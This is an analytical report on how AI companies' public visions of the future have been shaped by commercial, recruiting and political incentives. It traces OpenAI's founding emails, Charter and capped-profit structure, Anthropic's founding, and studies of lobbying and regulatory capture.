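# How AI companies describe a good future, and how commercial and political incentives shape what they say

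## The companies, their audiences and how to weigh what they say

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which converse, write software and carry out long tasks for users. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Besides selling products, these companies publish accounts of the future they say they are building. The accounts began with promises that all of humanity would benefit. Warnings of upheaval followed, then a claim by some executives that human-level AI would change daily life surprisingly little, and then, in late 2026, calls for limits on the most powerful systems.

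Speakers may make such a change because they have learned something, because the new message suits them better, or both. A statement can be correct even if it serves the speaker's interests.

### The companies

OpenAI, led by chief executive Sam Altman, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022, brought this kind of AI to a mass audience. Former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei runs the company, and its model is Claude. Anthropic has presented itself from the start as the company most concerned with safety, but some critics reject that description.

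Google DeepMind grew out of DeepMind, a London laboratory founded in 2010 that Google bought in 2014. Demis Hassabis leads it, and its main models are called Gemini. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, which owns Facebook. For several years Meta let anyone download its Llama models, while most competitors kept theirs private.

Microsoft has invested billions in OpenAI and sells AI to businesses and consumers under the name Copilot. It has also built its own models under Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. Its chatbot is Grok.

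Google, Meta and Microsoft could pay for AI research from their large, profitable existing businesses. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had to raise money from outside investors repeatedly, and part of what they offered those investors was a persuasive account of the future.

### AGI, superintelligence and stated visions

This report uses artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to mean AI that matches or beats people at most intellectual or economically valuable work, but companies also use other definitions. OpenAI's mission statement, quoted in Dahlgren's *From the AI company storybook*, refers to systems "generally smarter than humans". Google in 2024 described AI that aims to mimic the cognitive abilities of the human brain, according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026). Definitions vary even more outside the companies. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*,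 Lindsay (2025) found some that required only human-level ability and others that described a new form of transhuman life. A system could meet one of these definitions but not the rest. So when an executive predicts AGI within two years, readers can check little of the claim until the term is defined. An executive who says that AGI will arrive quietly may simply have adopted a less demanding definition.

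Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field.

A stated vision is a company's public description of the future it says it is building and of what would make that future good. Most are incomplete. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* criticizes company leaders for listing benefits (cures, abundance, better schooling) without giving a complete picture of the society that would follow. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* makes a similar criticism and adds that the usual talk of curing cancer and solving energy leaves open who will hold power and how people will get through the dangerous years before that future arrives. Those two questions also affect a company's own interests most directly.

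### Where the visions appear

A charter sets out an organisation's purpose and promises. Staff and recruits read it first, and journalists and litigants read it later, usually when someone suspects a breach. OpenAI's 2018 Charter is the best-known example.

The executive essay has become a genre. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compares Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, which is about a thousand words long, with Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is about ten thousand. Both men published their essays on their personal websites in autumn 2024 and addressed the general public, and neither announced a product or a technical result. Investors, employees and officials also read such essays, so it is hard to tell whom any given sentence is for.

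Testimony is different because other witnesses can dispute it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) recounts that at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Altman warned of AGI's dangers and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the same senators that AGI was not close. Policy papers and written comments go to the officials and legislative staff who draft rules. For example, Altman published a blueprint for regulation in April 2026, which Semafor's *Debatable* treated as an open attempt at influence. The last type of document is the prospectus, which a company gives to investors before it sells shares to the public. Securities law punishes material falsehoods and omissions in a prospectus.

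### Five explanations for a change of message

The simplest explanation for why a company revises its account is new evidence. For example, a model may do something its makers had expected to take years, or economists may look for mass layoffs and not find them.

Audience tailoring means saying different things to investors, staff, customers, lawmakers and voters because each responds to a different message. Zuckerberg's talking points for his 2018 Senate testimony included calling American technology companies a "key asset for America" and warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese firms. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites them as an early case of a company presenting its commercial interest to Washington as a matter of national security.

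A company may also be presenting itself as safer, more open or more patriotic than its rivals. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, one expert suggested that large companies back regulation when a competitor's conduct has become unpopular. Another thought that large companies want the law to require what they already do, so that only their competitors have to spend money to comply.

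Governments also put pressure on AI companies, since they write rules, award contracts and control exports. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) compares two texts by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In 2020 Pichai wrote that good regulation would consider safety, fairness and accountability. In 2025 he wrote that policy should address risks without holding back innovation. The later text comes from a Paris summit where the American vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity and not safety. Government pressure is a plausible explanation for the change, though competition also intensified over those five years.

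The remaining explanation is selection, which doesn't require anyone to change their mind. People who already believe in a vision found the companies and join them, and investors back founders whose beliefs suit the investment. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described the same process in universities, where companies can support academics who already sincerely share their views and need not pay anyone to adopt new ones. Sincerity is therefore a poor guide to whether money has shaped a company's views, since everyone there may mean what they say even though money may have determined who works there.

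Each explanation leads to different expectations about the record.

| If the cause is | The timing should be | Across audiences | Words and lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence | Soon after a new capability or a measured effect, and similar at companies that see the same thing | Investors, staff and lawmakers hear the same message | Lobbying shifts the same way as the essays |
| Audience tailoring | Tied to the occasion, with no lasting turning point | Messages differ within the same few weeks | Private positions depart from public ones |
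| Positioning against rivals | Soon after a rival's launch, scandal or announcement | Fairly consistent within a company, but contrasting with the rival | The company backs rules that cost its rivals more |
| Government pressure | Around elections, orders, bills and large contracts | The change shows first in documents for officials | Both move towards the government's priorities, and back when the government changes |
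| Selection | Slow, with jumps when founders leave or staff turn over | Consistent, even where consistency is awkward | They agree, sometimes at the company's expense |

The rows overlap in practice. A major model release and a change of president can fall within weeks of each other, and timing alone cannot then show whether a company changed its message because of new evidence or because of politics. Better tests are whether the company says the same thing to every audience and whether its lobbying matches, because an honest change of mind should show up everywhere, including where it is inconvenient. These tests are harder to apply because most lobbying conversations, unlike essays, are private.

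### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. Cheap talk can be true, but a listener may not learn much from it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender and a receiver whose action affects them both. It shows that in equilibrium the sender reports a range instead of an exact value, and conveys more information when the two sides' interests are closer. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, identical interests make full honesty possible, while directly opposed interests make every message uninformative.

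A small invented case shows why. Suppose that the disruption AI will cause lies somewhere between 0 and 1, that every value is equally likely, and that only the company knows it. The public wants to prepare for exactly the true level, but the company wants it to prepare for a level 0.1 lower. The public would not believe an exact figure, because it knows the company would understate it. The company can credibly say only whether the level is below or above 0.7, and the public then prepares for the middle of the reported range, 0.35 or 0.85. If the level is exactly 0.7, the company wants preparation at 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either answer. At every other level, it does better by telling the truth. If the company wanted preparation to be 0.25 or more below the true level, the public could learn nothing from what it said.

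A second example, also with invented numbers, uses probability. A listener thinks there is a 50% chance that change will be gentle. A company executive would offer reassurance with probability 0.9 if change will be gentle and 0.8 if it will not, since calm customers and regulators are useful in both cases. On hearing reassurance, the listener should raise the probability of gentle change by only three points, to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or 53%. If the executive offers no reassurance, the listener should lower it by 17 points, to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2), or 33%.

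Now suppose that the executive issues a warning. A warning might frighten customers and invite regulation, so a speaker who saw no danger would seldom give one. That makes it a costly signal, an act or promise that would hurt someone who did not mean it. Put the probability of a warning at 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.1 if it is not. A listener who started at 50% would then put the probability of danger at 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or 86%. But if warnings also attract investors by suggesting that the technology is powerful, or lead to rules that burden smaller rivals, speakers who see no danger will warn too. If the 0.1 becomes 0.5, the same warning moves the listener only to 55%. Much of the argument over executives' warnings is about how likely a speaker who sees no danger is to give one.

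The calculation overstates how reliable the executive is, because it assumes that the executive knows the truth. A sincere executive can still be wrong. Ten essays also don't count as ten independent pieces of evidence if the same incentive produced them all.

A signal is usually more credible when an outsider can enforce it or the speaker gives something up. A founding commitment, a promise made early in a company's life to limit its own profit, power or freedom to compete, looks like a strong example, though how much it proves depends on whether anyone could hold the company to it. OpenAI made such a commitment in its Charter, pledging to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first and to help it instead.

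Most corporate statements fall between empty talk and binding proof. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by the economist Navin Kartik, describes a continuum between speakers who can lie freely and speakers who can withhold information but cannot lie. An essay on a personal website is near the end where speakers can lie freely. Testimony is further along, since lying to Congress is a crime, and a prospectus is further still. But a catastrophe listed among a prospectus's risk factors is weak evidence that the executives expect one, because lawyers list every conceivable danger to protect the company from being sued over omissions.

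### What researchers have measured

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 count or code what company leaders say. Pérez-Urbina analysed 14 texts published between 2017 and 2025, two by each of seven people. Four of the seven ran AI companies or their parent companies (Altman, Amodei, Pichai and Suleyman) and three were investors. He coded the sentences for excessive faith in technology and for responses to concerns about AI. Five of the seven scored as more pro-technology in their later text. In 13 of the texts, the writer acknowledged risks and then managed, justified or resolved the concern in technology's favour. In the other, a manifesto, the investor Marc Andreessen acknowledged none.

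With two texts per person, though, a trend is only the difference between two points. Altman's two texts date from the same year but score far apart, which looks more like a change of occasion than of conviction. Pérez-Urbina gives the same warning and argues that the next step is to compare such statements with lobbying and product decisions.

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, studied one company, OpenAI, on a larger scale, using 424 articles from its website and 30 research publications dated from December 2015 to July 2025. On the website, "safe" and related words rose from 64 uses in 2022 to 687 in 2024, while phrases about benefiting humanity never passed 18 uses in any year and "ethics" peaked at seven. Only 3.8% of the web articles used any form of the word "ethics", compared with 17.2% of the 180 research publications that the team screened.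 This is modest evidence that OpenAI uses different vocabularies for different readers, although research papers are also longer and have their own conventions.

The yearly totals need more caution because they are raw counts and OpenAI was publishing more each year. The same word can also mean different things in different years. The count for "policy" peaked in 2017, probably because OpenAI was then writing about reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions.

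Barkett found four shared moves in the two essays. Each author denies being a prophet but prophesies anyway. Each presents AGI as the next step in a long historical progression, admits risks in a way that leaves the optimistic forecast intact, and describes a future that seems to need companies like his own without mentioning revenue or competitors. Because rivals have reason to sound different, Barkett attributes the resemblance more to the companies' shared position than to either man's character. He says it doesn't prove bad faith. Two essays are limited evidence for the larger claim, and he concedes that imitation or shared market pressure may explain part of the resemblance. Shared beliefs could also explain part of it, since Amodei worked at OpenAI before he founded Anthropic and people from the same circle may think alike.

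Studies of influence on government instead examine whether industry gets what it wants and how. The usual worry is regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Wei and colleagues count industry influence as capture only if the outcome also goes against the public interest. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with American experts from government, universities and civil society, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each expert a list of channels of influence and asked which mattered. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academia in 10 and information management in nine.

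Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was already captured. More of them feared weak rules or none than strict rules designed to keep out newcomers, and only three mentioned that companies might use regulation against competitors. This matters for the worked example because the burden on rivals is one of the two things that would mean a company lost little by issuing warnings. The study also notes, relying on press reports, that many companies which favoured regulation in public were much less supportive in private. It records what informed outsiders believed in early 2024, before AI companies became large spenders in American elections.

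*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a paper by Birhane, Angius and colleagues presented in June 2026, coded 100 news articles against a list of 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation (16% of articles) and that it amounts to red tape (15%). But 25 of the articles came from a pool that researchers had gathered because it dealt with the subject, while the other 75 came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the hand-picked articles and 3% of the Reuters ones. The two coders of each article initially chose identical labels for only 21 of the 100, and settled the rest by discussion. The list is very broad. It includes hyping the technology, minimising its risks and posing as a guardian of safety, so excited, reassuring and worried statements by a company could all count. The paper does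 not claim that any of this caused a particular rule.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. It examined 2,664 substantive public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, civil society groups and other government bodies cited more research and law. If companies were swamping officials with technical material, we would expect their comments to contain many citations. The paper found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture the information that regulators rely on. However, private meetings leave no comparable record, and the data do not show whose comments officials heeded.

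*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on whether they had kept commitments made from 2023 onwards, using 30 yes-or-no indicators and what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average was 53%, which left outsiders unable to confirm nearly half of what the companies had promised. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run a model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. These figures measure disclosure as much as behaviour, since a company has good reason to keep its security arrangements private.

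### Prophecy as a source of power

*The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay by James O'Sullivan that the magazine Noema published in December 2025, makes the most sweeping case against taking the visions at face value. O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, starts from the fact that the loudest warnings about superintelligence come from the people building it. He argues that the warnings benefit them by turning questions about workers, bias and surveillance into abstract puzzles about future machines, and by casting executives as reluctant guardians society cannot do without. In his account, that role calls for enormous capital, light regulation and decisions made by a few people.

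Companies also present AGI as inevitable. A forecast of AGI in five to 20 years is near enough to justify investment now but far enough off to postpone accountability. The investment it attracts leaves other kinds of AI research short of funding, which makes the forecast more likely to come true. As evidence that money outweighs the companies' stated ideals, O'Sullivan cites Altman's dismissal by OpenAI's board in November 2023. Staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within days.

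In the terms of the worked example, O'Sullivan holds that a speaker who saw no danger would warn of it almost as readily as one who did. If so, a warning from an AI executive should barely change anyone's view of the danger, but it could still be real. A drug company profits from saying that its drug works, and some of its drugs do work; a trial is how to find out which. O'Sullivan accepts part of this, writing that early theorists of superintelligence clarified real questions of control and long-term risk.

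The argument also explains too much. If warnings create a need for guardians and promises attract capital, nearly anything an executive says serves power, so knowing that a statement benefits the speaker no longer helps to judge whether it is true. Statements from people with different incentives are more useful. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, resigned from Google in 2023 to warn about long-term risks, and a listener who discounts Altman's warnings has less reason to discount Hinton's. The events of November 2023 are also mixed evidence. Commercial interests prevailed, but a board had first tried to remove the chief executive of one of the world's most valuable start-ups, which is hard to explain if nobody there meant what they said.

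O'Sullivan's argument about inevitability is stronger. Whether AGI arrives depends partly on what investors, companies and governments choose to do, so an executive who calls it unstoppable is presenting a choice as a fact, and the company gains from that choice. O'Sullivan also complains that the predicted date keeps receding, but anyone can check that against what the systems can do, regardless of who profits from the forecast.

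## Founding promises, 2014 to 2021

In early 2014, before he had an AI company, Sam Altman argued in a blog post, *Technology and wealth inequality*, that computers would take over nearly all manufacturing and routine work. If people could not find a new kind of work for billions of others, he wrote, there would be "a new idle class", and governments would have to give its members money. Paying every American adult $15,000 a year would cost about $3.5 trillion, a little over 20% of GDP, though cuts to existing benefits might recover about half.

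Smith (2026), in *AI's big messaging pivot*, repeats Altman's phrase as a warning but leaves out the "if", which makes his later optimism about jobs look like a sharper turn than it was. Altman also noted that people displaced by steam engines and factories had found other work, and he thought better education was probably the best remedy. He did take the possibility of job losses seriously enough to propose, in *Basic Income*, that Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, fund a study of unconditional payments.

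In 2015 Sam Altman wrote that the development of superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* recalled the line in 2026, when he asked for calmer rhetoric. Altman reasoned that such a machine could threaten people without hating them, by using up resources they depend on while it pursued an unrelated goal. He also worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, with less and less human work. Progress might then look slow until it was suddenly out of control. In a follow-up post he called for a new government agency, monitoring of companies, compulsory safeguards and public money for safety research. Dario Amodei, who later founded Anthropic, read drafts of both posts.

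These warnings are hard to explain as marketing, because Altman had no AI product to promote and no AI competitors that regulation could burden. Alarm was not the industry's standard message either. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg, whose company already had a large AI laboratory, called Elon Musk's fears "hysterical".

That remark appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages from Musk's lawsuit against Altman and from OpenAI's published replies to him. In a May 2015 email in the same collection, Altman told Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he suggested holding back a letter on regulation until the project was running, so that he could present it as the thinking of people building the technology.

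Altman's belief in the danger came before the business plan, but he was soon choosing when to express it. His argument for building a technology he thought could kill everyone also depended on the claim that AI was inevitable, which O'Sullivan criticises. Altman made that claim privately to Musk, who shared his fears, which suggests that he believed it, although he was also asking Musk for help.

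### DeepMind's conditions

DeepMind was the part of Google that worried them most. Its founders described their aim as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. When Google bought the company in January 2014, the press reported that the founders had insisted on an ethics board. The founders later said they had also obtained a ban on military uses.

Conditions of sale can be stronger than a published promise, because the seller can refuse to sell and a contract can bind the buyer. But the companies did not publish the terms, and Google did not name the board's members, so outsiders could not tell whether Google was keeping the agreement, let alone enforce it.

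OpenAI's founders remained worried about DeepMind. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its philosophy was "one mind to rule the world". He gave no evidence for that description, and he was competing with DeepMind for staff at the time.

### OpenAI's launch and the market for researchers

OpenAI (2015) announced itself on 11 December as a nonprofit that would work for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It would encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Its backers, who included Musk, Altman, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services, had committed $1 billion.

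The announcement on OpenAI's website now says that AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed "as possible". The original wording was "as is possible safely", as quoted in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). The change does not look like self-protection, since the word "safely" would have helped OpenAI justify keeping its models private.

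Privately, the founders discussed the announcement largely as a way to hire people. Three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that the whole point was to attract top talent. Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, wanted a message that would appeal to the researchers they hoped to recruit. Musk suggested a version for the general public, so that people would root for OpenAI, and a longer one for recruits. OpenAI launched during the week of the field's biggest technical conference, and Altman had heard that DeepMind was cornering his recruits there.

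In his draft of the opening, Musk said the pay would be low compared with other offers. In the published version, OpenAI said instead that the work would be difficult. The day after the launch, it raised the founding researchers' salaries from $175,000 to $275,000, on top of a stake in Y Combinator's start-ups. According to Brockman's figures from February 2016, Facebook's laboratory had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba about $1.25 million a year, while DeepMind had offered John Schulman $250,000. Joining OpenAI was therefore a large financial sacrifice for only some of the founding researchers.

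Researchers were scarce and OpenAI could not match the highest offers, but its noble purpose made up part of the difference. Altman reported that recruits were joking about DeepMind's counteroffers because DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. The pitch could work only on people who cared about the mission, and a researcher who turned down a million dollars gave good evidence of caring. The founders' sincerity is harder to judge from these emails, because either sincere or cynical founders would have needed the researchers and written much the same announcement.

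In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2025), Altman responded to the recruitment theory by saying that OpenAI had chosen to be a nonprofit because its founders expected to run a research laboratory and had no plan for a product or revenue. He said that with hindsight he would have set it up differently. The emails mostly support what he said about products, but the founders had considered commercial arrangements from the start. Altman's first proposal combined a nonprofit with "startup-like compensation", and three weeks before the launch Musk suggested that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better.

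The $1 billion figure was also partly about presentation. Musk proposed it because $100 million would sound hopeless beside the spending of Google and Facebook, and he promised to cover whatever others did not give. By February 2016, according to the index of trial documents at Tech Emails, Altman was asking him for $20 million a year for three years. Fortune (2024), citing OpenAI's own account, reported that Musk eventually donated less than $45 million and everyone else just over $90 million. OpenAI had said at the launch that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the $1 billion in the first few years, so the shortfall did not contradict its spending plans. But OpenAI had far less money available than the public had reason to believe.

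### What "open" meant

Altman argued publicly that AI should be shared widely so that many systems of similar power would keep any single bad actor in check. *Should AI Be Open*, an essay republished by the Future of Life Institute, objected that nobody could count on "using" a vastly superhuman machine as they would a tool. After a critic sent the essay to Musk in January 2016, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that it would make sense to become less open as AGI came closer. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still right for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

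This is the clearest case of a private reason missing from the public account. OpenAI did tell the public that its openness had limits. Two months later, Brockman prepared an answer for Wired saying that OpenAI might hold back dangerous technology, and on an early mission page OpenAI promised not to keep information private for private benefit but said it expected to withhold information for safety. It didn't mention that openness also helped with hiring, and that this reason for sharing might weaken once OpenAI was famous enough to hire without it.

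OpenAI's tax filings also changed. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI said in its filings for 2016 and 2017 that it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". Willison compared successive versions of the mission statement and noted that OpenAI cut part of it in 2018.

### The 2017 fight over control

By mid-2017 the founders no longer thought donations would be enough. Sutskever estimated that the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion, a sum far larger than the nonprofit had raised. In July Brockman reported that he and Sutskever agreed with Musk that a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be any longer.

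The negotiations that followed were about who would own and run a new company. Musk wanted initial control, which he said would change quickly, and Brockman understood that Musk wanted 50% to 60% of the equity. In September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that the plan could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that they had founded OpenAI partly because they feared Demis Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship. They told Altman they did not understand why he cared so much about being chief executive. They also criticised themselves for letting the prospect of financial return drive their decisions, and for staying quiet about control because they expected their equity to be good enough.

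This letter is the best evidence in the emails that the ideals were sincere. The people who sent it risked losing their largest donor and their own shares to object to a concentration of power, and they had no recruits to impress. The letter is also evidence of self-interest, which they admitted.

Musk ended the talks that day. Two days later his liaison, Shivon Zilis, told him that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the nonprofit. Yet on 6 November Brockman wrote in his journal that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a company with a public purpose that can also make profits for investors. Musk's lawyers used the entry to argue that the founders had deceived him. OpenAI published more of it in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), including Brockman's view that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because it would be a lie if they converted three months later.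 OpenAI treats this as proof that the two men were scrupulous, since they never accepted Musk's terms. The longer extract supports that, but Brockman also predicts in it that Musk would "correctly" say they had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit.

Both sides chose their extracts for a lawsuit, and Musk now owns a competitor. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reported that, at the trial in May 2026, Musk's lawyer confronted Brockman with another line from his 2017 journal, in which he asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. Brockman testified that his stake was worth almost $30 billion.

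Less than two years after OpenAI's launch, its founders were already bargaining over equity, and some of them were still worrying about dictatorship as they did so. Money therefore mattered earlier than in the usual story, in which OpenAI began as an idealistic laboratory and was corrupted by money later.

### The 2018 Charter

In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI's biggest tool was "the moral high ground". To keep it, he said, OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, treat its duty as owed to humanity, and make clear that it would not destroy the world in a race to build AGI. Much of this reappeared in the Charter OpenAI published that April. Brockman plainly saw the commitments as useful, but apart from reputation, he also argued that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies.

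OpenAI's board could enforce any part of the Charter by overruling or dismissing the managers. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could act if the charity abandoned its legal purpose, a much broader test than whether it had kept a particular promise. Members of the public had no practical way to sue.

In 2018, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A draft that Altman sent to Musk a week earlier used "creative work", so the final version covers far more of the economy. Adopting the definition had no drawback for OpenAI at the time, but applying it honestly could hurt the company later if admitting that AGI had arrived or was close triggered other obligations. OpenAI did not say how to measure "most" work or who would decide, which left the judgment to its own board.

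**Broadly distributed benefits.** OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". Keeping this promise might mean refusing an exclusive contract with a government or a dominant company, which could be the most valuable one on offer. Only the board could have insisted on refusing, and it would have had to decide what "unduly" meant.

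**A primary duty to humanity.** A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests first. In April 2018, OpenAI said its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. It had no shareholders then, so it gave up little by saying this. But in the same passage it said it expected to need substantial resources, and Altman was already designing an investment with a capped return, as Zilis had told Musk in March. The promise would constrain OpenAI once it had investors who wanted something that was bad for the public. Humanity cannot sue, so the board or an attorney general would have to enforce the duty.

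**Long-term safety.** OpenAI committed itself in its Charter to doing the research needed to make AGI safe and to getting other developers to use that research. Keeping this commitment would require staff and computing power and would delay releases. The Charter sets no budget or deadline, so a board member would have had trouble proving a breach.

In its stop-and-assist clause, OpenAI wrote that it feared the late stages of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

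Honouring this promise could require OpenAI to give up nearly everything it had as an independent business. The company did not ask rivals to promise the same in return, which counts in favour of its sincerity. But OpenAI alone would judge whether the conditions had been met. If a rival's scientists put their chance of building AGI within two years at 60%, and OpenAI's scientists put the rival's chance at 30%, the Charter names no one to settle the disagreement, and the two-year trigger is only an example. OpenAI would also have to agree that the rival shared its values. In 2018 the most likely candidate was DeepMind, whose leader OpenAI's founders had described as a possible dictator. The rival could not have enforced the clause, because it had no contract with OpenAI.

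OpenAI also had less to lose when it made the promise than it would later. Musk put OpenAI's chance of remaining relevant next to Google at 0% that December. A laboratory that expects to lose gives up little by promising to help the winner, and might gain a place on the winning side. The clause could seriously test OpenAI's commitment only if OpenAI grew valuable and a rival pulled ahead. The newsletter essay *Their principles* points out that OpenAI's 2026 principles no longer contain the clause.

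OpenAI also committed to technical leadership, saying that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Unlike the other commitments, this was something a commercially ambitious company would have wanted anyway. The stop-and-assist clause gave OpenAI a reason to stop competing in one circumstance, but this commitment gave it a safety reason to continue in most others.

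**Cooperation.** OpenAI said it would work with other institutions and provide public goods, which then included publishing most of its research. That meant giving its results to better-funded competitors. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Tesla, had warned in January that open research might be helping Google "for free". OpenAI added that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce publication, so it could stop publishing without breaking its promise. Outsiders could not easily check whether safety was the real reason.

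OpenAI told lawmakers much the same thing it told its staff. In written testimony to a House committee that month, Clark (2018), then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, described the organization as a nonprofit working to ensure that powerful AI benefits all of humanity.

### The capped-profit company

In March 2019, OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a company that could take money from investors and give employees equity (OpenAI, 2019). The nonprofit controlled the company. Investors and staff signed agreements putting the Charter first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

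OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. An investor who contributed $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have paid out $600 million, the investor would keep all of it and the nonprofit would gain nothing from the cap. If it would have paid out $5 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit $4 billion. The cap would benefit the nonprofit only if OpenAI became one of the most successful investments in history, but the nonprofit could then receive enormous sums.

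Whether a cap of 100 times the investment was generous depends on the odds of reaching it. An investor with a 1% chance of reaching the cap and a 99% chance of losing everything would break even on average. With a 5% chance, the average return would be five times the investment. OpenAI said that the multiple reflected the risks and that it expected to set lower caps in later rounds. A year before OpenAI announced the cap of 100, Altman had been discussing a cap of 50 with large companies.

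OpenAI removed one obstacle to keeping its promises by getting investors to sign away their priority. It also repeated that it would merge with another organisation to avoid a race, even if investors received nothing. But the agreements gave the public no new power to enforce these promises. Keeping them still depended on the directors, and the announcement left room for change.

Five days before publication, Altman sent Musk a draft that said OpenAI had not been able to raise enough money as a nonprofit, and that its leaders had feared converting to a for-profit would mean giving up the mission. The published version omitted both statements. It said instead that no existing legal structure struck the right balance, and that OpenAI might update the arrangement "as the world changes". OpenAI later removed the profit cap.

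### Anthropic's reasons for leaving

Anthropic's founders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, had all worked at OpenAI under these commitments. In 2021 they set out to build reliable AI systems that people could understand and steer. Dario Amodei has since said the group believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, but that computing power alone would not give them good values. He denied that they had left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, and said it was more productive to pursue their own vision than to keep arguing against someone else's.

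Anthropic's founders made it a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits with a public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty. Anthropic did not adopt a clause like the one in OpenAI's charter, which promises to stop competing with and start assisting a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first.

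Anthropic's founders gave up senior positions at OpenAI, which suggests conviction, but they also gained control and ownership of a new laboratory. They justified building frontier models much as OpenAI's founders had when they worried about Google, arguing that people concerned about safety need to work on the most capable systems to have much influence over them. Both times, people who feared a race responded by adding another competitor to it. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had presented OpenAI's mission to Congress in 2018.

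## Predicting upheaval and asking for regulation, 2021 to 2023

In his March 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman predicted that AI would push the price of many kinds of labour towards zero. He wrote that most people would end up worse off unless public policy adapted (Altman, 2021). OpenAI's statements over the next two years also predicted enormous change and said it would be good if society prepared for it. Altman proposed new taxes in 2021, and by May 2023 he was asking for licences, audits and international inspectors.

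### A dividend from companies and land

Altman expected software to read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, to do assembly-line work within ten, and to do almost everything, including science, in later decades. Chatbots were reading legal documents and giving medical advice well before the five years were up.

Moore's law is the observation that chips become twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. Altman argued that labour is the main cost at many stages of production, so if machines did the work, housing, education and food could halve in price every two years as well. At that rate, a $320,000 house would cost $10,000 after a decade.

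His own example, though, was a house that robots build on land the buyer already owns. The supply of land is fixed, and he expected its price to rise. Most people also live on wages. If AI cut a worker's pay by 90% and prices by 50%, that worker could buy only a fifth as much as before. Altman accepted that power would shift from labour to capital. He thought people would find new jobs, as they had after earlier technological revolutions, but that many of these would create little economic value in today's sense. He therefore expected taxes on income to work badly and proposed taxing capital instead.

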